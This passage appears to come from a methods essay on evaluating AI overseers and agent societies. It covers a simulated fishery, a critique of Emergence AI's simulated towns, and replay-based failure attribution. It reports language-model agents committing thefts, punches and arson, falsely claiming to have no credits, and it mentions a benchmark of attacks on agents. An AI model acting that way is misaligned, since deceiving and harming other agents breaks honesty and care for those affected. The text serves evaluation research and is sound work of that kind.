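By this test, ordinary drought does not excuse the model's collapses on the lake, because the stock survived 7 of 10 droughts under the fixed quota. This conclusion depends on which overseers are compared. Without any quotas, the stock collapsed in 18 of 20 runs, so at least 8 of the 10 drought runs must have collapsed. An evaluator who compared only those runs with the model's 9 collapses in 10 would probably have blamed the drought. A range of overseers containing only language models would also be inadequate, since they may all share a weakness, as they did on Shi and colleagues' benchmark.

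Suppose that in a harsher drought the stock collapses in all ten runs under every overseer in the range. The evaluator can then close the fishery completely. If the stock still collapses, no quota could have saved it. If it survives but the agents starve, the environment left the overseer with a choice between two bad outcomes, and the evaluator has to judge whether it chose well. It is also worth replacing the fishing agents with ones that run on a different model. If the stock then survives under the same overseers, the collapse was partly due to the original agents and not to the drought alone.

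Ten failures in ten runs are still compatible with a survival rate of up to 26% for that overseer at the usual 95% confidence level. Even if the collapse was forced, the overseer may be partly responsible, because its quotas may have brought the collapse forward by several months. A second measure, such as the month in which the stock fell below the threshold, would show whether they did.

### No list of environments is complete

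An evaluator can test only a few of an endless number of environments, and no number of runs removes that limitation. The model might be harmless in the next environment, or far worse, and an overseer that looks best across the whole range might lose to one that nobody thought of. Gringras tried to estimate how reliably a single score could summarise a model's safety across benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to support any decision about deployment.

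The best reply is to limit the claim to the environments tested. Ye and colleagues propose an audit card for this. Researchers state the claim, list the choices that might affect it, and decide in advance which ones to vary and what result would count against the claim. They then report the results and narrow the claim to fit. A claim that holds under every change is robust, and one that holds only under some realistic conditions is limited in scope. A claim that depends on something with no real-world counterpart, such as bullet points in a prompt, is sensitive to the implementation. If the evidence is too thin, the verdict is inconclusive.

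Suppose the claim is that the model raises the collapse rate by at least 30 percentage points compared with the fixed quota. If more runs confirmed the present rates, the claim would be limited in scope, because it would hold in drought but not in mild weather. If it held only when the fishing agents' prompts were in prose, the effect would reflect the test more than the model. With ten runs per combination, the evidence is inconclusive so far.

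A single environment can show that the model can do harm, but no finite set of environments can show that it never will. Estimating average harm requires testing environments in roughly the proportions the overseer will meet in use. If one year in five is dry where the model will work, its expected effect is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 points, rather than the 40 found when half the runs had drought.

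## The Emergence World towns as a worked case

Emergence World, the best-known simulated society of 2026, is a good test of the methods described so far. Emergence AI, an American company, ran five simulated towns of ten language-model agents each for up to 15 days. Every town had the same map, tools, rules and ten characters, including a conflict mediator and a resource strategist. Only the model behind the agents differed. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four.

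The agents vote on new laws, which need 70% approval. Their energy drains constantly, recharging costs credits, and an agent with no energy left dies. Each agent starts with three credits and can get more by persuading the others to reward its achievements or by stealing. Emergence AI counted every successful punch, theft and act of arson as a crime.

| Model behind the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | How long the town lasted | Confirmed lies about having no credits |
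|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 15 days | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 15 days | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | about 4 days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | up to 7 days | 0 |
| All four | 352 | 3 | 15 days | 7 |

Gemini's town had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it also lasted nearly four times as long. Both towns had about 46 crimes a day, and violations made up a similar share of all actions (5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok). A ranking by total crimes therefore partly reflects how long each town's agents survived.

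Crime and extinction also need separate explanations. Agents could die only if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them, so a punch could not kill them. Thefts and fires might have made it harder to recharge, but no agents died in the Gemini town, which had 683 crimes, and all of them died in the GPT-5-mini town, which had 2. Emergence AI reports that the GPT-5-mini agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive.

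The choice of outcome changes which town looks worst. Some agents told others that they had no credits and would soon shut down, although the town's records showed credits in their accounts. The Claude town had no recorded crimes, but Emergence AI confirmed 18 of these false messages there, more than in any other town. That count overstates the problem, because a lie sent to five agents counts five times.

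### No model governed a town

Some press reports wrongly described the experiment as putting a single model in charge of each town. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* said each model was "in control of simulated towns occupied by 10 AI agents" and reported that Grok's town collapsed after "96 hours of oversight". Angelo (2026), in Fortune's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, described five simulations, "each governed by a different AI". Euronews (2026) more accurately described worlds "populated with 10 agents powered by AI models".

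No agent in these towns had authority over the others. Grok was the model behind all ten residents of its town, and the residents made their laws by voting. The closest thing to an official was the Town Hall Administrator, a language-model agent that checks proposals for clarity and duplication and carries out the ones that pass. According to Emergence AI, it never acts on its own initiative.

These towns therefore have no overseer's policy π. Emergence AI varied the model behind the residents, which is part of the environment *E*. Like the model swap in the simulated Nepalese town, this comparison cannot show that any one agent's decisions caused a town's outcome.

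This matters to a company that wants a model to manage other agents. A model whose copies live together peacefully might still write harmful rules for a different population, and a model that is violent as a resident might govern carefully. The five towns provide almost no evidence about either possibility.

### What identical rules can show

Emergence AI makes two statements about causation that are hard to reconcile. When defining its measure of crime, it writes that a high count under identical rules indicates a tendency to coercion that is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". In the limitations section, it asks readers to treat its observations as illustrations, not "causal claims about the underlying models".

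The limitations section is more accurate. Because the rules were identical, they cannot by themselves explain why one town had more crime than another, though they may still explain much of the crime that occurred. Different rules might have stopped the Gemini agents from committing crimes, or led the Claude agents to commit some. Emergence AI tested only one set of rules, so its results cannot show how model and environment interact or how much of the variation comes from each.

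The rules did give agents some reason to commit crimes. Every agent has a need called Influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, though it also labels physical violence as criminal. A successful theft takes all the victim's credits, up to a limit of ten, more than three times what an agent starts with. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme crime, to use only if the character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Emergence AI included these tools to create moral dilemmas.

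One model might read the arson description as a prohibition and another as a cue to play a dramatic character, so some of the difference between the towns may come from how each model interprets the wording. Rerunning the towns with a plain ban on arson would show how much.

Other things changed along with the model. Each agent's prompt named the model it ran on, so the prompts were not quite identical. Emergence AI also kept each vendor's default settings for temperature and for how much text the model can take in at once. These differences are probably minor compared with the gap between 0 and 683 crimes, but an evaluator could easily remove the line that names the model.

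### One published run of each town

Emergence AI reports that it ran each configuration several times, and that the numbers varied but the general character of each town stayed the same. It published one run of each, which it calls representative, and did not state how many others there were. Readers therefore cannot see how much crime varied between runs of the same town, or judge whether the published run was typical. If "several" means three, then even if every run of one model had more crime than every run of another, a two-sided rank test would give a *p*-value no lower than 0.10.

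*Guardrails Between Agents*, a later paper, gives a rough idea of how much runs vary. It rebuilt the town from Emergence AI's published material and ran all ten agents on Grok. In three runs of the unmodified town, under identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. This range can't be used as a margin of error for the original towns, because the rebuild used a newer Grok model, shorter runs and its own software, and most of its crimes were intimidation, which Emergence AI's count leaves out. Still, a population of Grok agents can get through a short run without a single crime, so one crime-free run is weak evidence that a model is peaceful.

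If Emergence AI's unpublished runs resembled the published ones, chance is still a poor explanation for a gap as large as 0 against 683. The case that the model had a large effect is therefore fairly good. Chance could more easily explain the smaller differences, which several of Emergence AI's most interesting conclusions depend on.

### Neighbours or characters in the mixed town

Emergence AI found that models behaved differently in the mixed town than in their own towns, and argues that safety depends on the surrounding population as well as the model. It calls this normative drift, meaning that agents adjust to the norms of those around them.

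The table shows each agent's violations in the mixed town. They add up to 237, but Emergence AI's announcement gives 352 crimes for the same town, so the counts are best treated as approximate.

| Model | Character | Role | Violations | Share of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Flora | Resource strategist | 114 | 7.8% |
| Gemini | Mira | Behaviour analyst | 102 | 3.1% |
| Gemini | Anchor | Conflict mediator | 3 | 0.6% |
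| Grok | Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | 9 | 1.4% |
| Grok | Anvil | Capability architect | 1 | 0.2% |
| Grok | Genome | Agent scientist | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon | World explorer | 4 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Spark | Innovation leader | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude | Kade | Risk researcher | 3 | 0.07% |
| Claude | Lovely | Community anchor | 0 | 0% |

Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. The three Grok agents committed 10, which made up 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the town where every agent ran on Grok. Emergence AI suggests that a "low-violation majority" of neighbours restrained them.

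Normative drift is too flexible an explanation as it stands, because it can account for any result if the neighbours count as law-abiding when a model's crime falls and as lawless when it rises. Emergence AI describes the two Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". By headcount, law-abiding is the right description, since eight of the ten residents committed only 21 violations between them.

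The fall could also reflect which characters Grok received. Its 4.6% covers all ten characters, but its 0.4% covers only Blackbox, Anvil and Genome. The characters' profiles differ greatly in how much they encourage conflict. Anchor's recommends "physical confrontations", and Flora's suggests using resources to destabilise rivals. Gemini had both characters in the mixed town. Genome's profile instead calls for experiments on how agents can change their behaviour.

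Differences between characters can be large enough to explain the fall. The three Gemini agents shared a model and a town, yet their rates ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, a factor of 13. Grok's rate fell by a factor of about 11. If Blackbox, Anvil and Genome had already averaged 0.4% in the Grok town, and all ten agents there took the same number of actions, the other seven would have needed to average 6.4% for the town's rate to reach 4.6%. Flora exceeded that rate on Gemini, so this is possible, but Kade's rate in the Grok town was only 3.6%, so the remaining six would have had to average almost 7%.

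Emergence AI's log of the first 90 minutes in the Grok town contains some evidence for each explanation. It lists five hostile acts. Flora and Anchor, which ran on other models in the mixed town, committed two each. But Blackbox, which ran on Grok in both towns, threw the first punch.

A fair comparison keeps the character the same, and the published figures allow this across models only for Kade:

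| Model behind Kade | Kade's neighbours | Kade's violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Nine Claude agents | 0% (0 of 1,826 actions) |
| Claude | The mixed town | 0.07% (3 of 4,122 actions) |
| Grok | Nine Grok agents | 3.6% |
| Grok | The mixed town | No run |

Kade's rates show that the character alone does not determine the amount of crime. Emergence AI goes further and concludes from them that crime follows the model and not the role. But Kade's neighbours changed along with its model, and nine Grok agents probably gave it more reasons to retaliate than nine Claude agents would. The missing fourth row would show whether the mixed town restrained Grok. Kade's rates also do not show that roles are unimportant, given how much the three Gemini agents differed.

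Anchor's record suggests that an agent's profile and model interact. In one study with the rebuilt town, where every agent ran on Grok, *Guardrails Between Agents* attributes 827 of 917 crimes (90%) to Anchor. In the original mixed town, Anchor had the same profile but ran on Gemini, and it committed 3 of 237 crimes. It took fewer actions than Flora or Mira, but it also had the lowest crime rate of the three. An evaluator would blame the profile after seeing only the rebuilt town, or Gemini after seeing only the mixed town. The two towns also differed in other ways, so the contrast justifies testing for an interaction but doesn't prove one.

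The evidence that Claude picked up bad habits is weaker. On the tenth day, after Flora had set fire to Kade's home twice and to the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations. In its announcement, Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but retaliation explains Kade's behavior at least as well. The Claude town had no arson, so it doesn't show how a Claude agent reacts when another agent sets fire to its home.

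Chance is also hard to exclude. If Kade's three violations had fallen at random among its 5,948 actions in the two towns, all three would have landed in the mixed town about a third of the time. This calculation treats the violations as separate events, but they were a single episode in a single run, which makes chance even harder to exclude. Finding out whether the fires caused the thefts would require replaying the run from before the fires.

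Emergence AI also suggests that mixing models may have helped prevent runaway escalation, because the mixed town had fewer crimes than the Gemini town. But the mixed town also had fewer Gemini agents. Its three Gemini agents committed 219 violations, close to three tenths of the Gemini town's 683 crimes, which is about 205. Crime in the mixed town eventually leveled off, but seven of its ten agents died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes.

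### The runs that would settle it

Emergence AI has released its logs, so the first check needs no new runs: anyone can count the violations by Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in the Grok town. If their combined rate was about 0.4% there as well, the choice of characters explains the fall. If it was closer to 4.6%, the neighbours or chance must explain it.

New runs could then separate the model's effect from the character's. The evaluator arranges the ten characters in a circle and, after each run of the mixed town, moves every model one place along. After ten runs, each character has run on Claude and GPT-5-mini twice each, and on Grok and Gemini three times each. Flora's profile is probably responsible if Flora commits many crimes on every model, whereas Gemini is probably responsible if crime moves to whichever characters run on it.

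An evaluator can measure the effect of neighbours by keeping one resident exactly the same and changing the other nine. Blackbox could use Grok in every run, with nine Grok neighbours in one set of runs and nine Claude neighbours in the other. If Blackbox's violation rate were lower among the Claude neighbours, the difference would be an effect of the population. Repeating the test with Anchor would show whether peaceful neighbours can restrain a character instructed to seek conflict.

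The main outcome in all of these experiments could be crimes per living agent per day, with deaths counted separately, so that a town does not look peaceful because its residents died. The towns get their weather and news from live sources, which the evaluator should turn off or replay identically in each run. Emergence AI's towns ran in real time, so a full run takes about two weeks, but many can run at once.

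To test what a model does in charge of a town, the evaluator would have to add an overseer, because even with these changes the towns would still have no overseer. This could be a mayor who can change the laws, the price of recharging and how residents earn credits. The ten residents would keep the same models and profiles in every run. The mayor would be Claude in one set of runs, Grok in another and a program following fixed rules in a third. With 20 seeds per set, that makes 60 runs.

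The choice of residents also matters. A town of Claude agents had no crime for a mayor to prevent, and GPT-5-mini agents may die before any law takes effect. Gemini agents would be a better first choice because they committed hundreds of crimes and all survived, so a mayor could make things better or worse. The evaluator should then repeat the comparison with Grok agents, because a mayor who reduces crime among residents who stay alive may not help a town that is about to run out of energy.

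## Finding the decisive decision by reading the log or replaying the run

Comparing whole runs showed that the model's policy raises the risk of collapse on the lake, but not which of its decisions were responsible. In one of the model's three collapses in mild weather, the overseer raised the monthly quota from five tonnes per agent to six in April. Reports on the stock got worse from July. In September, a fishing agent asked the overseer to close the fishery, the overseer refused, and the stock collapsed in October. To find the decisive decision, an evaluator can read the log and form a judgement, or replay the run from an earlier point with one decision changed.

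### Reading the log

Reading the log takes much less computation than replaying the run, and evaluators often leave it to a language model, called a judge. In Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, judges read the logs of failed runs by teams of language-model agents and had to identify the agent responsible and the step where the decisive mistake occurred. The best method named the right agent a little over half the time but the right step only about 14% of the time, as Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay*. *AgenTracer* reports that reasoning models are generally less than 10% accurate on this kind of task.

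These scores depend on which labels count as correct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a failure often has several plausible explanations, and that benchmarks that accept only one are largely why judges have seemed so inaccurate. Other benchmarks may overstate judges' accuracy. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that a judge that always named the last step would be right 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks.

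*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids after-the-fact labels by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step, inserting an error there and letting the run continue. It kept only the runs that then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so the step with the error was the right answer. This produced 12,326 failed runs with 18 kinds of error. But an inserted error can leave traces that a natural one would not. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the recorded reasoning of one agent system in the benchmark stops at the inserted error, so a judge could find the step without understanding the task. Every failure in the benchmark also has a single decisive step by design, which may not be true of the lake's collapses.

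*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which a single corrected action would have reversed the failure. Even with this target, the judge only estimates whether a correction would have worked, since nobody tests it.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished log cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. It cites a study of multi-agent systems in which agents often failed to check their work even when the run succeeded. Similarly, the overseer on the lake may refuse to close the fishery even in runs where the stock survives.

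They had a similar problem when they used 24,000 recorded runs from ActBench, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, to find which route into the agent's material led to the most unsafe actions. Replies from online services carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks they could classify, because the benchmark's designers had chosen that route, and in a nearly identical 84.9% of the classified unsafe runs. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service replies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data cannot show whether the route mattered.

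*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes that language models found in an agent's logs with the results of rerunning the agent. The researchers restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and measured how often it went on to succeed. They called the step with the largest fall in the chance of success the decisive step. Four OpenAI models then read each log and marked the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the decisive step, and the measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps they marked. The two newest models also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

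The 7 out of 188 is a harsh score, because in simulated repeats the researchers' own method found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. The other result is noisy too, because with 16 continuations on each side of a step, a real fall from 35% to 25% would look like no fall about a third of the time. However, a more practical test supports the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measurements would raise its expected success from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting at the steps the judges chose would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

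The judges tended to mark the step where the agent stated a wrong diagnosis in full or acted on it, but the chance of success had usually fallen earlier, often while the agent was only reading files. In the lake case, someone reading the log would notice September's refusal but could easily miss April's small increase.

### Restoring a run and changing one decision

Replay tests a suspected decision directly. For April's quota, it works like this:

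1. During the run, save the complete state at the end of every month. This includes the stock, every agent's memory and message history, and the position of every stream of random numbers.
2. Restore the state from the end of March and check that it matches the original.
3. Impose the recorded April quota of six tonnes and let the run continue 40 times.
4. Restore the same state, set the April quota at five tonnes and let the run continue 40 times.
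5. Compare the number of collapses.

Suppose the stock collapses in 24 of the 40 continuations with six tonnes and in 12 of the 40 with five. The April increase then raised the risk of collapse by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 51. All 80 continuations start from one run, so they show only that the decision was harmful in that situation. To show that the model tends to make harmful decisions in April, the evaluator would have to replay April in many runs.

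The unedited continuations in step 3 are essential because a second attempt often succeeds without any correction. Canale and Soulis showed this with 62 failed runs in a simulated back office, where agents handled refunds and product recalls. When they restored a run at a random step and repeated the agent's original action, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. They therefore scored each proposed correction by its success rate minus the rate with the original action at the same step. By this measure, corrections from Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 points.

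A plausible correction can also make the outcome worse. In one run, seven models each rewrote the email the agent sent at step 43. All five continuations from each rewrite succeeded, compared with one of five from the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

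Rerunning the whole task is a poor substitute for replay. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems three times each with the same settings, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original problem. One team of agents had to work out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve but never found the weather records. In a rerun, it still lacked the records, guessed 30% from general patterns and passed.

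Changing a decision can prevent a bad outcome even if an earlier decision was the original mistake. For example, closing the fishery in July might save the stock even if April's quota had endangered it. If only April's quota is lowered, the same overseer stays in charge and may raise the quota in May. Changing a single decision can therefore have a small effect even when replacing the whole policy has a large one.

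### Tracking the risk through a run

An evaluator who doesn't yet suspect any particular decision can restart the run from several points without changing anything. Shen and colleagues' curves work this way, except that they track success rather than collapse. For the lake, the results might look like this:

| Restart from | Collapses in 40 continuations |
|---|---|
| Start of the run | 12 (30%) |
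| End of March | 14 (35%) |
| End of April | 28 (70%) |
| End of June | 32 (80%) |
| End of July | 40 (100%) |

The risk rose by 70 points over the run, 35 of them in April. The overseer's April decision accounts for 25 of those 35 points. In replays from the end of March, the risk was 35% when the overseer decided afresh and 60% when the evaluator imposed the six-tonne quota. The other 10 points came from everything else that month, such as how well the fish bred and how much the agents caught. Shen and colleagues could attribute a fall in the chance of success to an action because their formula assumes a deterministic environment, but the lake is not deterministic.

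September's refusal may still have mattered, even though the stock collapsed in every replay from the end of July. The 100% risk was measured with this overseer in charge, and it may refuse to close the fishery every time. The curve compares each decision with what the same overseer would usually do, so a mistake it always makes doesn't raise the risk. To find out whether the stock could still have been saved, the evaluator has to impose a closure in September. The judges' marks in Shen and colleagues' test have the same limitation, since a better agent might have avoided an action that made no difference to this agent's chances.

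Often no single step stands out. Shen and colleagues classed a failure as a cliff if one step accounted for at least half of the total loss, and as erosion otherwise. Erosion accounted for 30 of the 47 failures. They could more reliably establish a point of no return, after which the agent's chance of success stayed below 15% with 95% confidence. Each curve of the agent's chance of success took 331 continuations on average, about 55 of which only tested the judges.

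### Redrawing a decision

Shah's Causal Agent Replay software automates this kind of search. It can force a different action at a chosen step, change what a tool returned, edit the agent's history or switch to another model from that step on. Its basic operation is to repeatedly redraw the decision from the same model and continue the run, which shows how much the outcome depended on the original draw.

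Redrawing a decision also changes every later decision. In the lake run, redrawing January's decision lowers the risk of collapse from 100% to 30%, and redrawing April's lowers it to 35%. January would look slightly more important even if its quota were harmless, because redrawing it also gives the overseer another chance in April. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment.

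For the lake, this rule picks July. Redrawing July's decision means restarting from the end of June, and 8 of 40 continuations from that point survive. None survive when August's decision is redrawn. July was therefore the last chance to avoid collapse, but April's decision did the most damage because it raised the risk most. The result also depends on the number of continuations, since with only five per step, a survival rate of 20% would be hard to distinguish from zero.

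Shah tested the method only on small synthetic models that he had built to have a known answer. In a model with three steps, the rule correctly found the decisive middle one. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and redrawing one step at a time overstated their combined effect. For such cases, Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the credit between the steps. These tests show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold, but they don't show how well the method finds decisive steps in real runs of language-model agents.

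### When no single change is enough

Suppose the overseer raises the quota in both April and June. The stock might survive only if the evaluator reverses both increases, or reversing either one might be enough. A ranking of the most important decisions would put April and June at the top in both cases, even though the two cases support different conclusions.

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search for all the minimal repairs, which are sets of changes that prevent the failure only if every change in the set is made. The method starts from a graph of which messages influenced which others and discards every message that could not have affected the failure. It then replays the run with each remaining message corrected on its own, and finally with pairs corrected together, skipping any pair that contains a message whose correction was enough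 by itself.

In 90 artificial cases, the method found every minimal repair of one or two messages with an average of 25.3 replays, compared with 56.3 for trying every combination. It also found them all in 24 arithmetic problems solved by teams of four small language models. Testing one message at a time missed every case where two messages both had to be repaired. But the method needs a nearly complete graph. Hiding 10% of the graph's connections reduced the share of cases with a fully correct answer from 100% to 55%.

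Li and colleagues' method would need changes before it could find pairs of overseer decisions. To save replays, it considers only pairs of messages from different agents, neither of which influenced the other. The April and June quotas fail both conditions, because they come from the same overseer and the April quota affects the stock reports that the overseer reads before June. The method found no answer in the 30 artificial cases where one faulty message influenced the other. An evaluator could drop the restriction and test every single change and every pair, but 12 monthly decisions give 12 single changes and 66 pairs. Running 40 continuations of each, plus 40 of the unedited run, takes 3,160 continuations for one collapse.

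The method also needs a correct version of every message. Li and colleagues had the correct versions because they had introduced the errors themselves. On the lake, the evaluator has to decide what each quota should have been, and would naturally use the comparison policy to do so.

### Identical snapshots that replay differently

Replay relies on the restored state matching the original. The usual check is to compare hashes, short codes calculated from the saved data that will almost certainly differ if any of the data has changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this check can fail badly.

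One experiment used 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script replaced the language model, so the model could not cause any differences. Each state was restored five times, and each restored program started with the same seed as the original run. All the hashes matched, and the five copies of each state behaved identically. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

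The saved states had not recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so a restored copy started the sequence again instead of continuing from the point the original run had reached. On the lake, this would be like restoring the state from the end of March and then using January's random numbers to determine how well the fish breed in April. Every copy would contain the same error, so comparing the copies would not reveal it.

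When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position in the random sequence and restored it along with everything else, all 24 states matched the original run at both failure rates. Rebuilding each state by repeating the recorded steps from the beginning worked equally well. Without fixed seeds, the five copies differed from one another in 17 of the 24 states at one failure rate and 22 at the other.

None of these differences changed a task's final result, because the script retried whenever a tool failed, so an evaluator who checked only final results would have missed them. The researchers did not test whether such differences change what a language model does. They could easily matter on the lake, since breeding draws directly affect whether the stock survives.

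A snapshot can miss data held in memory as well as random numbers. In a second environment, AppWorld, the software at first kept using old databases in memory instead of the restored files, and it gave no error message. The researchers found the problem by checking the restored state. After they cleared the old databases, all 25 restored copies behaved identically.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a replay certificate, which is a measurement of how often restored runs agree with a separate reference. The reference can be the original run or a state rebuilt from its record, but not another restored copy. They found no such measurement in any of the replay methods they discuss, including Causal Agent Replay and *Who&When Pro*.

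The evidence needed in the certificate depends on the claim. If the evaluator wants to say what would have happened in that particular run, a restored run with no changes must reproduce the original exactly. To test this for the lake, the evaluator could restore all 20 of the model's runs at the end of March, continue them unedited and count how many match their original logs.

If the claim is only about odds, restored runs need only produce the same distribution of outcomes, within a margin chosen in advance. Checking this looser requirement can take more runs. To show that two collapse rates near 50% are within 10 points of each other, an evaluator needs about 430 continuations of each kind.

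The two researchers focus mainly on claims that something in an agent's history made it fail. They describe four ways to test these claims from a restored state: correct an error in the history, attribute the same text to a different source, replace the suspect text with harmless text of the same length, or insert an error. If a false stock report seems to have caused April's increase, the evaluator can correct the report and see whether the overseer still raises the quota. But the edited history must still fit the world. If the evaluator changes April's quota in the overseer's memory but leaves the stock depleted, the overseer faces a situation that might never arise.

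### What would have happened in this run

Continuing a run with fresh random draws shows how a decision changed the odds. In the lake run, keeping the quota at five tonnes lowers the risk of collapse from 60% to 30%. If the evaluator instead reuses the original run's draws, there is only one continuation, in which the stock either collapses again or survives. That outcome shows whether the April increase made the difference in this run.

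The theory behind this uses a structural causal model, which gives each variable a function that calculates it from its causes and a random term. The lake's formula, *Y* = *f*(π, *E*, *U*), is a compressed version. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe the three steps of answering a counterfactual question with such a model:

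1. Abduction: work out which random draws are consistent with what happened.
2. Action: replace the decision in question.
3. Prediction: recalculate the outcome with the new decision and the same draws.

Abduction is trivial in a simulation that records every random draw. If some draws are hidden, the evaluator has to infer them, and the answer can depend on an assumption that no number of runs can test.

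A single fishing agent is enough to show the problem. Each month it obeys the quota, cheats or stays ashore. Suppose many repeated runs give these probabilities for April:

| April quota | Obeys | Cheats | Stays ashore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tonnes | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Five tonnes | 20% | 50% | 30% |

In the recorded run, the quota was six tonnes and the agent cheated. The evaluator wants to know what the agent would have done with a quota of five tonnes and the same random draws.

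Suppose the program draws a number *U* between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the three actions. If cheating gets the lowest part of the range, the agent cheats under six tonnes when *U* is below 0.3 and under five tonnes when *U* is below 0.5. Since the agent did cheat under six tonnes, *U* was below 0.3, so it would certainly have cheated under five tonnes as well.

Now suppose the order is obeying, cheating, staying ashore. Under six tonnes, the agent cheats when *U* is between 0.5 and 0.8. Under five tonnes, it cheats when *U* is between 0.2 and 0.7 and stays ashore when *U* is higher. The agent cheated under six tonnes, so *U* was between 0.5 and 0.8. Under five tonnes, it would still have cheated in two thirds of that range and stayed ashore in the other third.

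Both programs produce exactly the percentages in the table, so running either one a million times under each quota would not show which is right. But they give different answers for this agent in this run, and if the stock was close to the threshold, they may also differ on whether a lower quota would have saved it. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if every model with the same causal graph and the same observed probabilities gives the same answer, so this counterfactual is not identifiable.

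An extra assumption can determine which action the agent would have taken in a counterfactual. Oberst and Sontag propose the Gumbel-max model, which scores each action by adding the logarithm of its probability to a separate random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell-shaped curve. The agent takes the action with the highest score. In the counterfactual, the probabilities change but the random numbers stay the same.

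In the example, lowering the quota multiplies the probability of cheating by 1.67, of staying ashore by 1.5 and of obeying by 0.4. The score for cheating was already the highest and now rises the most, so the agent would still have cheated. Under this model, an agent switches to another action only if the change multiplies that action's probability by more than it multiplies the probability of the action it took. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. It seems reasonable, but they acknowledge that it cannot be tested with data.

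Triantafyllou and colleagues rely on noise monotonicity instead. This assumption puts the possible actions in a fixed order and requires that a larger random number never leads to an earlier action in that order. They prove that this is enough to identify the counterfactual. The assumption doesn't limit how the agents behave, but Triantafyllou and colleagues note that it does limit which counterfactuals are possible. Both programs in the example satisfy it, each with its own order, so an evaluator who adopts it still has to justify the choice of order.

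An evaluator who controls the whole simulation knows which program produced the run, but what "would have happened" still depends on how that program turns random numbers into actions, which is an arbitrary choice. Listing the actions in a different order, for example, can change the answer without changing any probability. An evaluator who reports that the stock would have survived should therefore describe the method used and check whether another reasonable one gives the same answer. This choice doesn't affect estimates of how much a decision changed the odds, because they depend only on the probabilities. Even without assuming a particular method, an evaluator can use repeated runs to narrow the answer for a single run to a range, known as bounds on the probability of necessity.

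### Replaying models that run on someone else's servers

Exact replay requires a language model to give the same reply to the same request, and hosted models often don't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model on another company's servers, and none of the four replies matched the original, though four is a tiny sample and the company may have ignored the seed. When they used a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched. Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly if it handles one request at a time. Deterministic software such as Thinking Machines Lab's allows exact replay even when requests are grouped, but only the server's operator can install it.

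An evaluator can still reproduce the part of the run before the change. Luan and colleagues' software records every reply from a model or tool. To replay a run, it restarts the system, checks that each request matches the original, and supplies the recorded reply. Everything it restored this way matched the record exactly. From the chosen step on, the models answer live.

When the software reused the recorded steps up to the chosen step, the same failure recurred in 81% of attempts across 536 failed runs, compared with 68% when the researchers reran the whole task. The improvement was about 26 percentage points when the software could reuse nine or more recorded steps, and about 10 when it could reuse only two or three. Chance and the outside world still affected what happened after the chosen step. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request normally in the original run but rejected it during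 the replay.

Some runs cannot be restored even on the evaluator's own machines. Shen and colleagues could rebuild 74% of the runs they tried and excluded the rest, whose output changed from one attempt to the next. If the excluded runs failed for different reasons from the others, the results will not represent all failures.

If the overseer runs on a hosted model, the realistic aim is to estimate how April's quota changed the odds of the outcome. The evaluator can fix the weather and the breeding draws, reuse the recorded replies up to March, and set April's quota without querying the overseer. The overseer's replies will vary from May on, so each quota being compared needs many continuations. Running the 20 fishing agents on a local model would remove most of the variation, because together they make 20 times as many decisions as the overseer.

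## Dividing an effect among the overseer, the other agents and the environment

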